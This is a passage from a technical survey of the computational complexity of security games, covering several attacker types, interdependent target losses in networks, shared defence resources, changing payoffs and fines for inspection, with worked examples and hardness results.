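- For each entry, a *choice* type gets 1 from its target if unguarded and 0 if guarded. It always gets 0 from the good target. It attacks the entry unless the guard is always there, in which case it goes to the good target.
- For each pair of entries that cannot both be chosen, a *conflict* type gets 1 from either entry if unguarded and 0 if guarded. It always gets 1 from the bad target. It attacks one of the two entries if that entry has no coverage at all, and otherwise goes to the bad target.

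Every other target gives these types −1. Two entries conflict if they are in the same clause or if one is the negation of the other, so the example has four conflicting pairs and eight types. The next table shows the defender's payoffs summed over all eight types.

| Coverage | Total from choice types | Total from conflict types | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Always guard "x" and "not y" | 6 | 4 | 10 |
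| Always guard "x" and "not x" | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Always guard all four | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Guard all four half the time | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Each fully guarded entry adds 1 to the sum, and each conflicting pair with some coverage on both entries subtracts 1. Removing all coverage from one entry of such a pair never lowers the sum, so some best plan guards a set of entries with no conflicts. Such a set contains at most one entry from each clause. It can contain one from every clause exactly when the formula has a solution, here x true and y false. The defender's gain over having no guards can then equal the number of clauses, which is 2 in the example. An algorithm that always found the optimal Stackelberg strategy would therefore solve every satisfiability problem.

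This game is hard because coverage that sends one attacker type to the good target may send another to the bad one, even when guards are not scarce. Its payoffs are only −1, 0, 1 and 2, whereas the knapsack reduction for one type with several attacks needs large numbers. A table indexed by payoffs, which works for some games with several attacks, therefore cannot give a fast exact method here unless P equals NP.

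Strong hardness also rules out some approximation methods. The grid method from the section on NP-hardness runs in time polynomial in the inverse of the margin of error. Unless P equals NP, no such method exists for games with several types. With N equally likely types, the defender's best average payoff in the reduction is a multiple of 1/N, so approximating it to within 1/(3N) would be enough to determine it exactly.

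For satisfiability formulas in which each variable appears only a few times, it is known to be NP-hard even to distinguish a formula with a solution from one in which some fixed share of the clauses must fail. The reduction turns these two cases into games whose best average payoffs differ by a fixed amount, however large the formula. Approximating the best average payoff to within a small enough fixed margin is therefore also NP-hard.

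Exact methods remain practical when there are few attacker types, because for a fixed number of types k, the number of LPs, n^k, is polynomial in the number of targets n. With many types, a defender has to use mixed-integer programs or heuristics without such a guarantee.

### Adding guards when types can trade targets

For an attacker who cannot observe the patrols, Li and colleagues extended the 2011 Nash algorithm, which adds guards gradually while keeping both sides in equilibrium. Each attacker type now has its own threshold θ. The defender still needs only one threshold, φ, because the value of a guard depends on the total attack probability at a target and not on which types contribute to it.

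With several types, the attackers may have to trade targets as coverage rises. Suppose two equally likely types choose between targets 1 and 2.

| | Target 1, unguarded | Target 1, guarded | Target 2, unguarded | Target 2, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Type 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

If both targets have the same coverage, below one half, type 1 prefers target 1 and type 2 prefers target 2. Above one half, their preferences are reversed, so the types have to swap targets, although the total attack probability at each target stays the same.

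With many types, a trade can involve a long cycle of types and targets. The algorithm finds the right trades by solving a minimum-cost flow problem, which means finding the way to send given amounts through a network at the lowest total cost. Here the amounts are attack probabilities, and the cost of assigning a type to a target is the logarithm of how fast coverage lowers that type's payoff there. In the example, the rates are 4 and 4 before the swap and 2 and 2 after it, so the swap reduces the cost. Logarithms are necessary because a product of rates determines whether a cycle of trades is worthwhile, while a flow problem adds costs.

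The algorithm repeats these steps until it has placed all the guards:

1. Reassign attacks among the targets where each type is indifferent, at the lowest cost and without changing the total at any target.
2. Add coverage where the defender is willing to, at rates that keep every type's choices optimal, until some type's set of equally good targets changes or a target reaches full coverage.
3. If no coverage can be added, move attacks towards the targets that prevent it, which lowers φ. A binary search finds how far φ can fall.

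The third step deals with newly attacked and saturated targets, as in the 2011 algorithm.

### Fast in tests, without a proof

Li and colleagues tested the algorithm on random games with equal numbers of evaders and sites, up to about 40 of each. They drew whole numbers from 1 to 10 for the resource amounts and payoff coefficients, or from −10 to −1 where the model requires negative values, and averaged the results over 20 games of each size. The number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the size of the game and stayed below 80 on average. The time per round grew roughly with the cube of the size, and the average total time stayed below about 250 seconds. They wrote the whole program, including the flow solver, in Python, so a faster implementation should be possible.

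The proven limit is much weaker. For any type and target, the target's payoff is above, below or equal to the type's threshold. With n types and s sites, this allows 3^(n·s) combinations. The proof shows that the algorithm cannot keep returning to the same combination, but not that it avoids most of them. The resulting limit is

2s + 4s·3^(n·s)

rounds. For ten types and ten sites, that is about 2 × 10⁴⁹. The 2011 algorithm, in which no target returns to an earlier state, has a much better limit.

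Li and colleagues also found no family of games on which their algorithm takes more than a polynomial number of rounds. Random tests could easily miss such a family, since the Lemke-Howson algorithm is often fast in practice despite its exponential worst case.

Some of the added complexity is unavoidable. Li and colleagues reduced minimum-cost matching with fractional amounts to a catcher-evader game in which any Nash equilibrium gives a minimum-cost matching. Each vertex on one side becomes an evader, each vertex on the other side becomes a site, and an edge of cost w becomes a payoff that falls at the rate e^w. If a cycle of trades could lower the cost of the matching, some evader in the cycle would do better at another site. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria of these games can therefore also solve these matching problems. This makes a linear-time algorithm unlikely, but it is no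 evidence against a polynomial-time one, because matching problems can be solved in polynomial time.

### When equilibria are interchangeable

Li and colleagues stated that the equilibria of every catcher-evader game are interchangeable, as they are with a single type. In his 2026 note, Conitzer writes only that interchangeability appears to hold for the simple game with several types when the game is generic, meaning it has no special numerical coincidences. He cites a manuscript by OpenAI's ChatGPT-6 Astra.

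The restriction is necessary, as one can see by extending the example above. Add targets 3 and 4, and types 3 and 4 who value them exactly as types 1 and 2 value targets 1 and 2. Neither pair of types has any interest in the other pair's targets. All four types are equally likely, a guard is equally useful to the defender at every target, and there are two guards. The game has these two equilibria, among others:

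| | Coverage of targets 1 to 4 | Targets attacked by types 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First equilibrium | 1/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| Second equilibrium | 3/4, 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2, 1, 3, 4 |

In both equilibria, each target is attacked with probability 1/4, so the defender is indifferent about where the guards go. But combining the defender's coverage from the second equilibrium with the attacker's strategy from the first does not give an equilibrium, because type 1 attacks target 1 for an expected payoff of 1 when target 2 would give 1.5.

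The example requires type 1 to be as likely as type 2, and type 3 to be as likely as type 4. Otherwise, a trade would change the total attack probabilities, and the defender would no longer be indifferent. Precise estimates would rarely be equal, but the probabilities are equal when an analyst who lacks better information gives every type the same one.

### The open problem

Conitzer asks whether any algorithm can compute a Nash equilibrium in polynomial time when the defender has identical guards and each attacker type makes one attack. The input lists every target and every type. He first prepared the question for a research programme at the Simons Institute in 2015.

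Conitzer advertised the security problem again in 2026, along with an open problem about designing economic mechanisms, in a post titled *More on AI and math*. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro suggested approaches and found special cases of the security problem that it could solve, but it did not settle the main question. In a later post, *Even more on AI and math*, Conitzer reported that the same model had solved the mechanism design problem after his colleague Ryan O'Donnell suggested looking for a proof of NP-hardness, but the security problem had still not been solved.

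An NP-hardness proof is unlikely to settle whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium in these security games. Every such game has a Nash equilibrium, and an algorithm can quickly check a proposed one. If finding one were NP-hard, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers are easy to check, which few computer scientists believe. A hardness result would more likely be a proof of PPAD-completeness, as for general two-player games. A search of arXiv and the news in early December 2026 found neither such a proof nor a polynomial-time algorithm.

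## 2017 to 2020: targets whose losses depend on each other

So far, the models with several attacks have added up the losses from each target, but this gives the wrong total for the only two bridges to an island. Suppose the defender suffers a loss of 1 if one bridge is destroyed, because traffic can use the other, and a loss of 10 if both are. The bridges are two of four targets, the defender has two guards, and the attacker hits both bridges. If the defender tosses a coin to decide whether to guard the bridges or the other two targets, the expected loss is 5. If the defender picks one of the six pairs of targets at random, the expected loss is 10/6 + 4/6, or about 2.33, although each target is still guarded with probability 1/2.

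### A network with two critical pairs

In *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources*, Wang and Shroff illustrate the problem with a network of 20 nodes. They measure a network's value by squaring the number of nodes in each connected part and adding the squares, so the whole network is worth 20² = 400. Removing node 1 leaves the other 19 nodes connected and worth 19² = 361, a loss of 39. Removing node 3 cuts off one other node from the remaining 18, which leaves a value of 18² + 1² = 325, a loss of 75. Removing node 2 causes the same loss as removing node 1, and removing node 4 causes the same loss as removing node 3.

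| Nodes lost | Sum of the separate losses | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 78 | 238 |
| 3 and 4 | 150 | 142 |

Removing both node 1 and node 2 splits the network into two parts of nine nodes, worth only 81 each. Removing both node 3 and node 4 causes a slightly smaller loss than the sum of the losses from removing each alone.

The example is a zero-sum game in which each side can choose one of these pairs or a single node. In equilibrium, the defender guards one pair or the other, with probabilities that make the two pairs equally attractive to the attacker.

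| Losses the defender assumes | Guard 1 and 2 | Guard 3 and 4 | Actual expected loss at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of separate losses | 0.34 | 0.66 | 157 |
| Actual losses | 0.63 | 0.37 | 89 |

A defender who adds up the separate losses expects to lose 51, but loses 157 on average if the attacker hits nodes 1 and 2, which have no guard 66% of the time.

Splitting the guards would be even better, although the example doesn't allow it. When two targets are dangerous only in combination, guarding one of them prevents most of the loss that guarding both would prevent. A single guard at node 1 reduces the loss from an attack on nodes 1 and 2 from 238 to 39. If the defender guarded nodes 1 and 3 with probability 0.87 and nodes 3 and 4 the rest of the time, no attack in the example would cause an average loss of more than about 65.

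### Treating combinations as targets

In Wang and Shroff's general model, each side has a payoff for every set of unguarded targets that the attacker hits, and another for every set of guarded targets that the attacker hits. The sets of targets that the defender can guard may form any collection, such as all the sets that fit within a daily budget. The attacker can hit at most L targets.

Their method separates the effect of each combination from the effects of its parts. Let B(U) be the attacker's gain from hitting exactly the targets in U when none of them has a guard. The *common utility* of U is

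I(U) = Σ (−1)^(|U| − |V|)·B(V),

where the sum runs over all subsets V of U, and |U| is the number of targets in U. For a single target this is just its value. For a pair it is the value of the pair minus the two separate values, which is 238 − 78 = 160 for nodes 1 and 2, and 142 − 150 = −8 for nodes 3 and 4. Adding the common utilities of all the subsets of U gives back B(U).

Wang, Liu and Shroff (2017), in *Non-additive Security Games*, interpret each combination as a "virtual target" with its own value. If guarded targets pay the attacker nothing, the attacker's expected gain is

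Σ I(U)·(probability that the attack includes all of U)·(probability that all of U is unguarded),

where the sum runs over all sets of at most L targets. This has the same form as the additive game, with combinations in place of single targets. If the losses really do add up, every common utility for two or more targets is zero, and the formula again needs only the coverage probabilities.

With 100 targets, two attacks and ten guards, the defender can place the guards in 1.7 × 10¹³ ways, but there are only 5,050 sets of one or two targets. The defender can therefore describe a mixed strategy with at most two numbers for each set: the probability that all its targets are unguarded and the probability that all its targets are guarded.

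### From probabilities back to deployments

The defender still needs to know which of these probabilities are achievable and how to turn them into daily deployments. Wang and Shroff answer both questions with geometry. The defender's mixed strategies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, with one corner for each deployment and very many dimensions. A linear transformation replaces the probabilities of deployments with probabilities for sets of targets. Projection then removes the coordinates whose common utilities are zero, because they never affect the payoffs.

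Every definite deployment remains a corner of the shadow, although in general a shape's corner can end up in the middle of its shadow. If that happened here, it would be unclear which deployment a corner of the shadow stands for. A definite deployment leaves each set either entirely unguarded or not, and either entirely guarded or not, so its coordinates are all zeros and ones, and such a point is never an average of other such points. The algorithm can recover the deployment from its corner by reading only the coordinates for single targets.

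The small polytope may still have too many sides to list, so the algorithm combines the ellipsoid method with the defender's best response, as Xu did. Let x(t) be 1 if the defender guards target t and 0 otherwise. The best-response problem is to choose a feasible deployment that maximises

Σ w(V)·(product of x(t) over the targets t in V)

for given weights w(V). Each guarded target earns a weight, and each combination that is guarded in full earns a further weight, which may be negative. The ellipsoid method finds the best point in the polytope, and a standard procedure writes it as a mixture of corners. With 100 targets and two attacks, the defender needs at most 10,101 different deployments.

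Wang and Shroff's result is an equivalence, like Xu's theorem for one attack. For zero-sum games with a fixed limit on the number of attacks, a polynomial-time algorithm exists for computing the defender's equilibrium strategy if and only if one exists for this best-response problem.

### Which games stay easy

When losses are additive, the best-response problem is the same for several attacks as for one. Zero-sum games therefore remain easy to solve when guards have different lists of targets, but become weakly NP-hard with a budget. Losses that depend on each other lead to new computational problems.

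| Dependent losses | Defender's limits | Best-response problem | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, two attacks | identical guards | quadratic optimisation | NP-hard |
| Tree network | a price for each guard | submodular minimisation | polynomial |
| Small separate groups | a price for each guard | trying every choice in each group | polynomial |

The first row marks the biggest change from the additive case, where one LP solves the zero-sum game with identical guards for any number of attacks. Wang and Shroff derive its hardness from quadratic optimisation, but one can also prove it directly. Suppose some pairs of targets are linked. The attacker has two attacks and gains 1 from hitting both ends of a link when neither has a guard, and nothing otherwise. The defender can hold the attacker to zero exactly when the available guards can occupy at least one end of every link. Deciding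 whether they can is the vertex cover problem, a standard NP-hard problem. (The model requires every unguarded target to be worth something to the attacker, but a small enough value doesn't change the argument.)

With five targets in a ring, for example, three guards can cover all five links, while two can cover only four. Two guards do best by leaving a random link open, which gives the attacker an expected payoff of 1/5. Since all the payoffs can be small numbers, no pseudopolynomial algorithm exists for such games unless P equals NP.

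Tree networks are easier, provided the defender pays for each guard instead of having a fixed number. Wang and Shroff's example is a sensor network in which an attacker tries to break connections and an IT manager decides where to install anti-virus software. For two attacks, the sum of squares from the 20-node example shows why trees are easier. It counts the ordered pairs of nodes that can reach each other, including each node with itself. A tree has only one route between any two nodes, so losing any node on that route cuts it. If two lost nodes lie on the same route, adding their separate losses counts the loss of that route twice. In a line of three sensors, losing one end reduces the measure by 5, and losing both ends reduces it by 8, not 10.

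Common utilities for pairs are therefore never positive in a tree, and a guard at one node can make a guard at another more useful but never less useful. Finding the best deployment is then a submodular minimisation problem, which can be solved in polynomial time. For two attacks, it reduces to finding a minimum cut in a graph. Where the network has loops, losing two nodes can block both routes around a loop, as with nodes 1 and 2. A guard at one of them then makes a guard at the other less useful, and the defender faces the kind of choice that makes vertex cover hard.

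### What the theorems say about many attacks

Wang and Shroff proved that computing the optimal Stackelberg strategy is also equivalent to finding the best response in general-sum games. This seems to contradict the 2011 hardness result, because the best response is trivial to compute when losses are additive and guards are identical.

The two results cover different cases. Wang and Shroff's theorem assumes a constant limit on the number of attacks because its proof solves one LP for each possible attack. In the 2011 reduction, the number of attacks grows with the knapsack. A footnote to Wang and Shroff's model says that a later section will drop the constant limit, but the published version drops it only for Nash equilibrium with additive losses and explicitly keeps it for the Stackelberg theorem. The paper's remark that all results for one attack extend directly to several is therefore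 too broad for Stackelberg strategies.

The proof for Nash equilibrium also has a gap. It multiplies each attack probability by the ratio of the defender's gain from a guard to the attacker's loss, then solves a minimax problem with the rescaled probabilities. The attacker in this problem maximises a rescaled payoff, while the real attacker maximises the original one. The difference matters even with one attack. In a simple example, targets 1 and 2 are worth 6 and 4 to the attacker when unguarded, and one guard can reduce either value to zero. The defender loses 10 from an unguarded attack on target 1 and 2 from one on target 2. The equilibrium coverage is 0.6 for target 1 and 0.4 for target 2, but the printed LP gives 5/6 and 1/6. Target 2 is then worth 3.33 to the attacker and target 1 only 1, so the attacker would always choose target 2, and the defender would want to move the guard there.

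In zero-sum games the ratio is always 1, so this problem doesn't arise. Xu's theorem covers one attack, and the 2011 algorithm covers several attacks with identical guards. In general-sum games with several attacks and guards with different abilities, the proof does not show that a Nash equilibrium is easy to compute whenever a best response is.

When losses depend on each other, a limit on the number of attacks matters even in zero-sum games. The input may need a separate value for every set of targets that the attacker can hit, and with 20 targets and up to ten attacks there are more than 600,000 such sets. A network can sometimes define all the values compactly, but the optimal strategies may still have to mix a huge number of sets. *Modelling Network Resilience* (2026) studies a game in which an attacker and a defender each choose a set of nodes. If every node is connected to every other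 and each side chooses exactly half of the nodes, the optimal strategies have to use every possible set of that size. With 40 nodes there are about 1.4 × 10¹¹ such sets, so column generation would take far too long. Computing a best response to a known mixed strategy is also NP-hard for either side in this game.

### Ignoring weak interactions

In many networks, most combinations of nodes have common utilities close to zero. Wang, Liu and Shroff use this to simplify games in which the defender pays for each guard. Their method sets every common utility smaller than a threshold ε to zero. If the remaining interactions divide the nodes into separate groups, the solver can find the best response by trying every combination of nodes within each group. This takes 1,024 trials for a group of ten nodes and about a million for a group of twenty.

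The error in the attacker's equilibrium payoff is at most 2^(L+1)·ε. In the 20-node example, a threshold of 10 removes the interaction of −8 between nodes 3 and 4 but keeps the interaction of 160 between nodes 1 and 2. The bound is then 80, but the payoff changes only from 89 to 92. In simulations on random networks and on an Italian communication network with 39 nodes, Wang and colleagues found that accepting a 10% error was enough to make the groups small.

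Clanin and Bhattacharya suggested replacing the whole game with its *nearest additive game*. They choose a value for each target so that the sums come as close as possible to the true payoffs, measured by squared error over all sets that the attacker can hit. There is always exactly one such choice. In a zero-sum game on a power grid, the nearest additive game overestimated the attacker's equilibrium payoff by 17.8%, compared with 36.3% for simply adding the values of single lines. (Anyone using this method should solve the least-squares problem directly. The explicit formula in the article gives wrong values even for two targets.)

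Applying the same idea to the attacks in the 20-node example gives a best fit with values of 92.3 each for nodes 1 and 2 and 72.3 each for nodes 3 and 4. The defender then guards nodes 1 and 2 with probability 0.56 and loses at most 105 on average. This is much less than the 157 from adding separate losses, but more than the optimal 89.

### When neighbours share their defence

Losses can also depend on each other in a single attack if its effects spread. In *Defending with Shared Resources on a Network*, Li, Tran-Thanh and Wu (2019) studied a defender who divides a total resource R, such as hours of police patrols, among the nodes of a network. The defender doesn't randomise, and the attacker hits the node where the damage is greatest.

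Neighbours can help each other. If node u receives r(u), its defending power is

p(u) = r(u) + Σ w(u, v)·r(v),

where the sum runs over its neighbours v, and w(u, v) measures how effectively the two nodes share. A patrol in one district can thus also respond to a robbery in the next, without making its own district any weaker. Each node has a lower threshold LB(u), enough to stop an attack from doing its full damage, and an upper threshold UB(u), enough to stop it from spreading.

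| Defending power of the attacked node u | Damage |
|---|---|
| At least UB(u) | none |
| At least LB(u) but less than UB(u) | g′(u) if some neighbour is below its own lower threshold, otherwise none |
| Less than LB(u) | g(u), which is at least g′(u) |

Repeatedly strengthening the node where an attack would do the most damage can fail badly. In one example, three nodes in a line have damage of 10, 1 and 10, and each has a lower threshold of 1 and an upper threshold of 2. There is no sharing, and R is 3. One unit at each node prevents all damage, because an attack has no weak neighbour to spread to. The greedy method instead gives one end node 2 units, which leaves 1 for the other two nodes. An attack on the other end node then does damage of 10.

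Li, Tran-Thanh and Wu instead fix a cap on the damage and compute whether R is enough to enforce it. Only the values of g(u) and g′(u), together with zero, can be the final damage, so a binary search quickly finds the lowest achievable cap. Checking a cap takes polynomial time in two special cases:

- **Attacks don't spread.** The two thresholds are equal at every node. Each node whose damage would exceed the cap must reach its threshold. These are linear constraints on the amounts r(u), so one LP checks the cap.
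- **Neighbours don't share.** Every node with g(u) above the cap must reach its lower threshold. If g′(u) is also above the cap, the defender must either raise u to its upper threshold or bring all its neighbours up to their lower thresholds. A minimum-cut computation finds the cheapest combination.

The second case is a weighted vertex cover problem, because the defender has to pay for at least one end of each relevant link. Each of these links joins a node that already has to reach its lower threshold to a node that otherwise needs no defence. The links therefore form a bipartite graph, and weighted vertex cover on bipartite graphs can be solved in polynomial time.

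With both spreading and sharing, the problem is NP-hard. The proof reduces from the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a logical formula as possible, where each clause requires several statements to be true at once. Each variable becomes two neighbouring nodes, one for true and one for false. One unit at either node protects both, and its position represents the variable's value. A clause's node needs no unit of its own if the variables have the values the clause requires. Otherwise it needs 1/q of a unit, where q is the number of clauses. For the clauses "x and y" and "x and not y", at most one can hold, so the defender needs 2.5 units to prevent all damage, one for each variable and half a unit for the clause that fails.

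Deciding whether the defender can prevent all damage is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee damage within any fixed multiple of the minimum unless P equals NP. Li, Tran-Thanh and Wu therefore compare their algorithm with the best possible plan for a defender with half the resource. Given R units, their algorithm finds a plan that allows no more damage than the best plan with R/2.

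To check a cap, the algorithm solves an LP with R/2 units. The LP can split the choice between strengthening a node and strengthening its neighbour into two fractions that add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is one half or more. The algorithm rounds fractions of at least one half up to 1 and the others down to 0, then doubles the resource at every node. Doubling the resource doubles every node's defending power, while rounding at most doubles what each node needs, so every requirement still holds.

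No rounding of this LP can guarantee a factor below 2. Suppose two nodes share perfectly, and an attack on the first does damage of 1 unless the first has a power of at least 1 or the second reaches its lower threshold of 1. Preventing the damage takes a full unit of defence, but half a unit satisfies the LP, because each condition can count as half met. The ratio between the true requirement and the LP's answer is called the integrality gap. A gap of 2 does not rule out a better algorithm of another kind, and Li, Tran-Thanh and Wu left open whether one exists.

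Sharing without loss to the giver suits police patrols better than doctors or medical supplies. *Defending against Contagious Attacks on a Network with Resource Reallocation* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2020) assumes instead that a node loses whatever it gives to a neighbour. Suppose an attack spreads from the centre of a star network to all the other nodes, and each node needs one unit of resource. One unit at the centre protects every node if nodes can share without loss, but the defender needs one unit per node if resources can only be transferred.

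Here a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether the defender can prevent all damage, because every node within reach of an attack must then be safe and the defender doesn't have to choose which nodes to protect. The problem becomes NP-hard when the defender has to accept some damage and choose which nodes to leave unprotected. It remains NP-hard even if the initial allocation and the attacked node are known, and also if transfers are impossible. Bai and colleagues gave an algorithm that limits damage to at most twice the minimum while using at most twice the resource. They showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can reduce both factors to a constant below 2 if the Unique Games Conjecture, an assumption about how hard certain problems are to approximate, is true.

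## 2018 to 2024: budgets for changing payoffs, enforcing rules and repeated play

A defender can spend its budget on changing what the attacker stands to gain or lose at a target, instead of on guards. This changes how much coverage the target needs. For example, a wildlife agency that can't afford another patrol may be able to raise the fine for poaching in part of a reserve, and a network administrator can make one computer look more valuable to intruders than it is.

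### Changing what the attacker wants

Shi, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Designing the Game to Play*, studied a game with identical guards and a single attack. The defender first changes the attacker's payoffs, within a budget, and then chooses the coverage probabilities. The attacker observes the result and attacks its best target. The defender's own payoffs don't change.

Suppose there is one guard and two targets, each worth 4 to the attacker if unguarded and 0 if guarded. The defender loses 1 from an unguarded attack on target 1 and 10 from one on target 2, so the defender wants to cover target 1 as much as possible without driving the attacker to target 2. The defender can cover target 1 more if it becomes more attractive to the attacker or target 2 becomes less so. The table shows the highest possible coverage of target 1 when the defender can change one payoff by 1, both in this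 game and in one with a third target identical to target 2.

| | Two targets | Three targets |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Raise target 1 from 4 to 5 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Lower target 2 from 4 to 3 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

Lowering target 2 is slightly better with two targets. With three, raising target 1 is better because it makes target 1 more attractive relative to both of the others at once.

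Shi and colleagues proved that some optimal plan never makes the attacked target less attractive or any other target more attractive, and spends nothing on targets outside the attack set. The defender doesn't know in advance which target should be attacked, so the algorithms try each in turn, as the basic method does with one LP for each target. The difficulty of each subproblem depends on how the budget counts changes.

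| Budget | What it limits | Example | Time for an exact solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | the change in each payoff separately | a ministry sets a range for each fine | n²·log(n) |
| L0 | the number of targets with a changed penalty | a few areas of a reserve become core zones | n³ |
| L1 | the total cost of all changes | a network administrator pays for each alteration | no polynomial-time method given |

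The L∞ form is easy because changing the payoffs at one target doesn't reduce the changes allowed at the others. The defender sets both of the attacker's payoffs as high as the limits allow at the intended target and as low as they allow at every other target, then solves an ordinary security game. Shi and colleagues sped up ORIGAMI for this purpose by finding the size of the attack set with a binary search.

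In the L0 form, the defender can change the attacker's payoff for attacking a guarded target by any amount, but at only a few targets. If the penalty is enormous, even a very rare patrol deters the attacker, so the defender can in effect remove a target from the game. The other useful change is to abolish the penalty at the target where the defender wants the attack. Choosing which targets to remove one at a time can give very poor results. In the following game from the paper, the defender has one guard and can change two penalties.

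| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, guarded | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Defender, unguarded | −1 | −10 | −10 |
| Attacker, guarded | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Attacker, unguarded | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The best plan removes targets 1 and 2. The guard can then spend practically all the time at target 3, and the defender gets 10. A greedy method that looks for the best single change starts by abolishing the penalty at target 2, which gives the defender 0.29. After that, no second change gives more than 0.48. (The payoff of 10 depends on the rule that the attacker must attack something, even at an expected loss of 10. An attacker who could stay at home would do so.)

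Shi and colleagues' exact algorithm avoids this problem by choosing all the removals together. For a given intended target and range of possible attack sets, the coverage of the intended target depends on a ratio of two sums over the remaining targets. David Eppstein and Daniel Hirschberg showed in 1997 how to find, in linear time, the subset that maximises such a ratio. There are about n² cases to try, so the total time is proportional to n³. In tests where the defender could change half of the targets and had one guard for every ten targets, a mixed-integer program usually reached its five-minute limit once there were 100 targets or more. The n³ algorithm took almost the same time as it did with a single guard.

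### When every change has a price

The L1 form is harder because budget spent on one target can't be spent on another. The attacker's expected payoff also contains the product of a payoff change and a coverage probability, as in the audit games with adjustable punishments, so the subproblem for each target is not a linear program. Shi and colleagues did not prove that this form is NP-hard.

Their general method allows only payoffs that are multiples of a small step ρ. A mixed-integer program can write such a payoff in binary digits and replace each product of a digit and a coverage probability with linear constraints. Rounding lowers the defender's payoff by at most the largest value, over all targets, of

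2ρ·(D′(t) − D(t)) / A(t).

If a guard is worth 20 to the defender at every target, the attacker gets 10 from any unguarded target, and the step is 0.01, then the loss is at most 0.04.

The solver doesn't need to solve most of these programs. For each possible attack target, it computes a lower bound on the defender's best payoff by having the defender spend the whole budget on making that target attractive. It computes an upper bound by assuming that the defender can spend the whole budget separately on every target. It can then skip any target whose upper bound is no better than the best lower bound found so far.

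In tests on random games, this branch-and-bound method solved problems with hundreds of targets in a few minutes, while mixed-integer programs without the bounds reached their 15-minute limit on the larger games. But the games may have been too easy to show much about solution quality. Spending the whole budget on one target came within about 0.4% of the optimum on average, and a standard solver for non-convex problems, which guarantees only a local optimum, did nearly as well as branch and bound.

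A simpler method works if all changes cost the same per unit and the budget is no larger than the absolute value of any of the attacker's payoffs. Some optimal plan then changes payoffs only at the attacked target and at most one other. If a plan makes two other targets less attractive, lowering the attacker's expected payoff by x at both costs at least 2x, because each payoff applies only part of the time. Raising the expected payoff at the attacked target by x costs at most 2x, because either its guarded or its unguarded payoff applies at least half the time, and the defender can change that one. The defender can therefore shift money to the attacked target until at most one other target still has a changed payoff. An algorithm can get within any chosen margin of the optimum by trying every pair of targets and dividing the budget between them in small steps.

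### Changing payoffs when there are several attacks

Clanin and Bhattacharya combined payoff changes with several attacks. The defender can set each of the attacker's payoffs to one of two values, and there is no overall budget, so the model resembles the L∞ form. That form has a simple solution when there is a single attack, but with several attacks the best choice can be a mixture of high and low values that is hard to guess.

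In one of their examples, there are three guards and two attacks, and an attack on a guarded target gives both sides zero.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Target 4 | Target 5 | Target 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender's loss, unguarded | 5 | 10 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Attacker's gain, low value | 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Attacker's gain, high value | 7 | 3 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 11 |

Suppose the attacker cannot observe the coverage, so both sides play a Nash equilibrium. The expected loss is 3.45 whether the defender chooses all the low values or all the high values, although the coverage is very different. If the defender chooses the low value for target 1 and the high value everywhere else, the loss falls to 2.62, the lowest for any of the 64 combinations.

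The threshold conditions for a Nash equilibrium explain this. The attack probabilities at the active targets depend only on how much a guard there is worth to the defender, which is the same at all of them. The targets' values to the attacker therefore affect the defender's loss only by determining which targets are active. With all the low values or all the high ones, the attacker always hits target 6 and divides the second attack among the other five. With the best combination, each of targets 2 to 5 is worth 1.36 to the attacker after coverage and target 1 is worth only 1, so the attacker ignores target 1. The three guards then divide their time among four targets instead of five.

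Clanin and Bhattacharya gave a pseudopolynomial algorithm for finding the best values under Nash play, which uses their classification of equilibria into seven types. It assumes that the range between one target's two values never overlaps with another target's range, either for guarded or for unguarded payoffs. The order of the targets is then the same whatever the defender chooses. The algorithm tries each type of equilibrium and each way of dividing the targets into groups. It then has to choose values for which the required coverage adds up to the number of guards. This is a version of the subset sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total, and a table like the one for knapsack can solve it. (The ranges in the example overlap, so the guarantee doesn't apply there. Clanin and Bhattacharya found the best combination by trying them all.)

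If the attacker can observe the coverage, finding the best values is weakly NP-hard. The problem is hard even when the two values for each payoff are equal. The defender then has no payoffs to choose but must still solve the ordinary Stackelberg problem with several attacks, in which deciding which attacks to deter is a knapsack problem. Under Nash play, the game is easy to solve once the payoffs are fixed, and the only difficulty is choosing them.

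These results don't prove that the Nash version is easier. The Stackelberg version might have a pseudopolynomial algorithm too, and Clanin and Bhattacharya did not show whether the Nash version is NP-hard.

### Inspectors, fines and many offenders

Fines also matter when the defender faces many small offenders instead of one attacker. Jalota, Ostrovsky and Pavone (2024) studied an administrator who sends a limited number of inspectors to places where people might cheat, in *When Simple is Near Optimal in Security Games*. Their examples include queue-jumping at minibus stands and parking without a permit. The people at each location know how often an inspector comes and decide whether to cheat, but they can't move to another location.

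Suppose queue-jumping is worth g to a passenger, the fine is f, and an inspector is at the stand with probability c. Nobody can jump the queue while the inspector is watching, so a passenger who tries to cheat expects

(1 − c)·g − c·f.

The expected gain from cheating falls to zero when c reaches g/(g + f), and cheating then stops. If jumping the queue is worth 5 and the fine is 45, an inspector needs to be there only 10% of the time. With illegal parking, the driver has usually parked before the inspector arrives and keeps the benefit even if caught. The expected gain is therefore g − c·f, and the threshold is g/f, or about 11% with the same numbers.

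Let p be the benefit to the administrator of preventing all the queue-jumping at a stand. Below the threshold, an inspector prevents cheating only while present, so the benefit at coverage c is c·p. At the threshold, the benefit jumps to p. In the example, this is a tenfold jump, from p/10 to p, when coverage reaches 10%.

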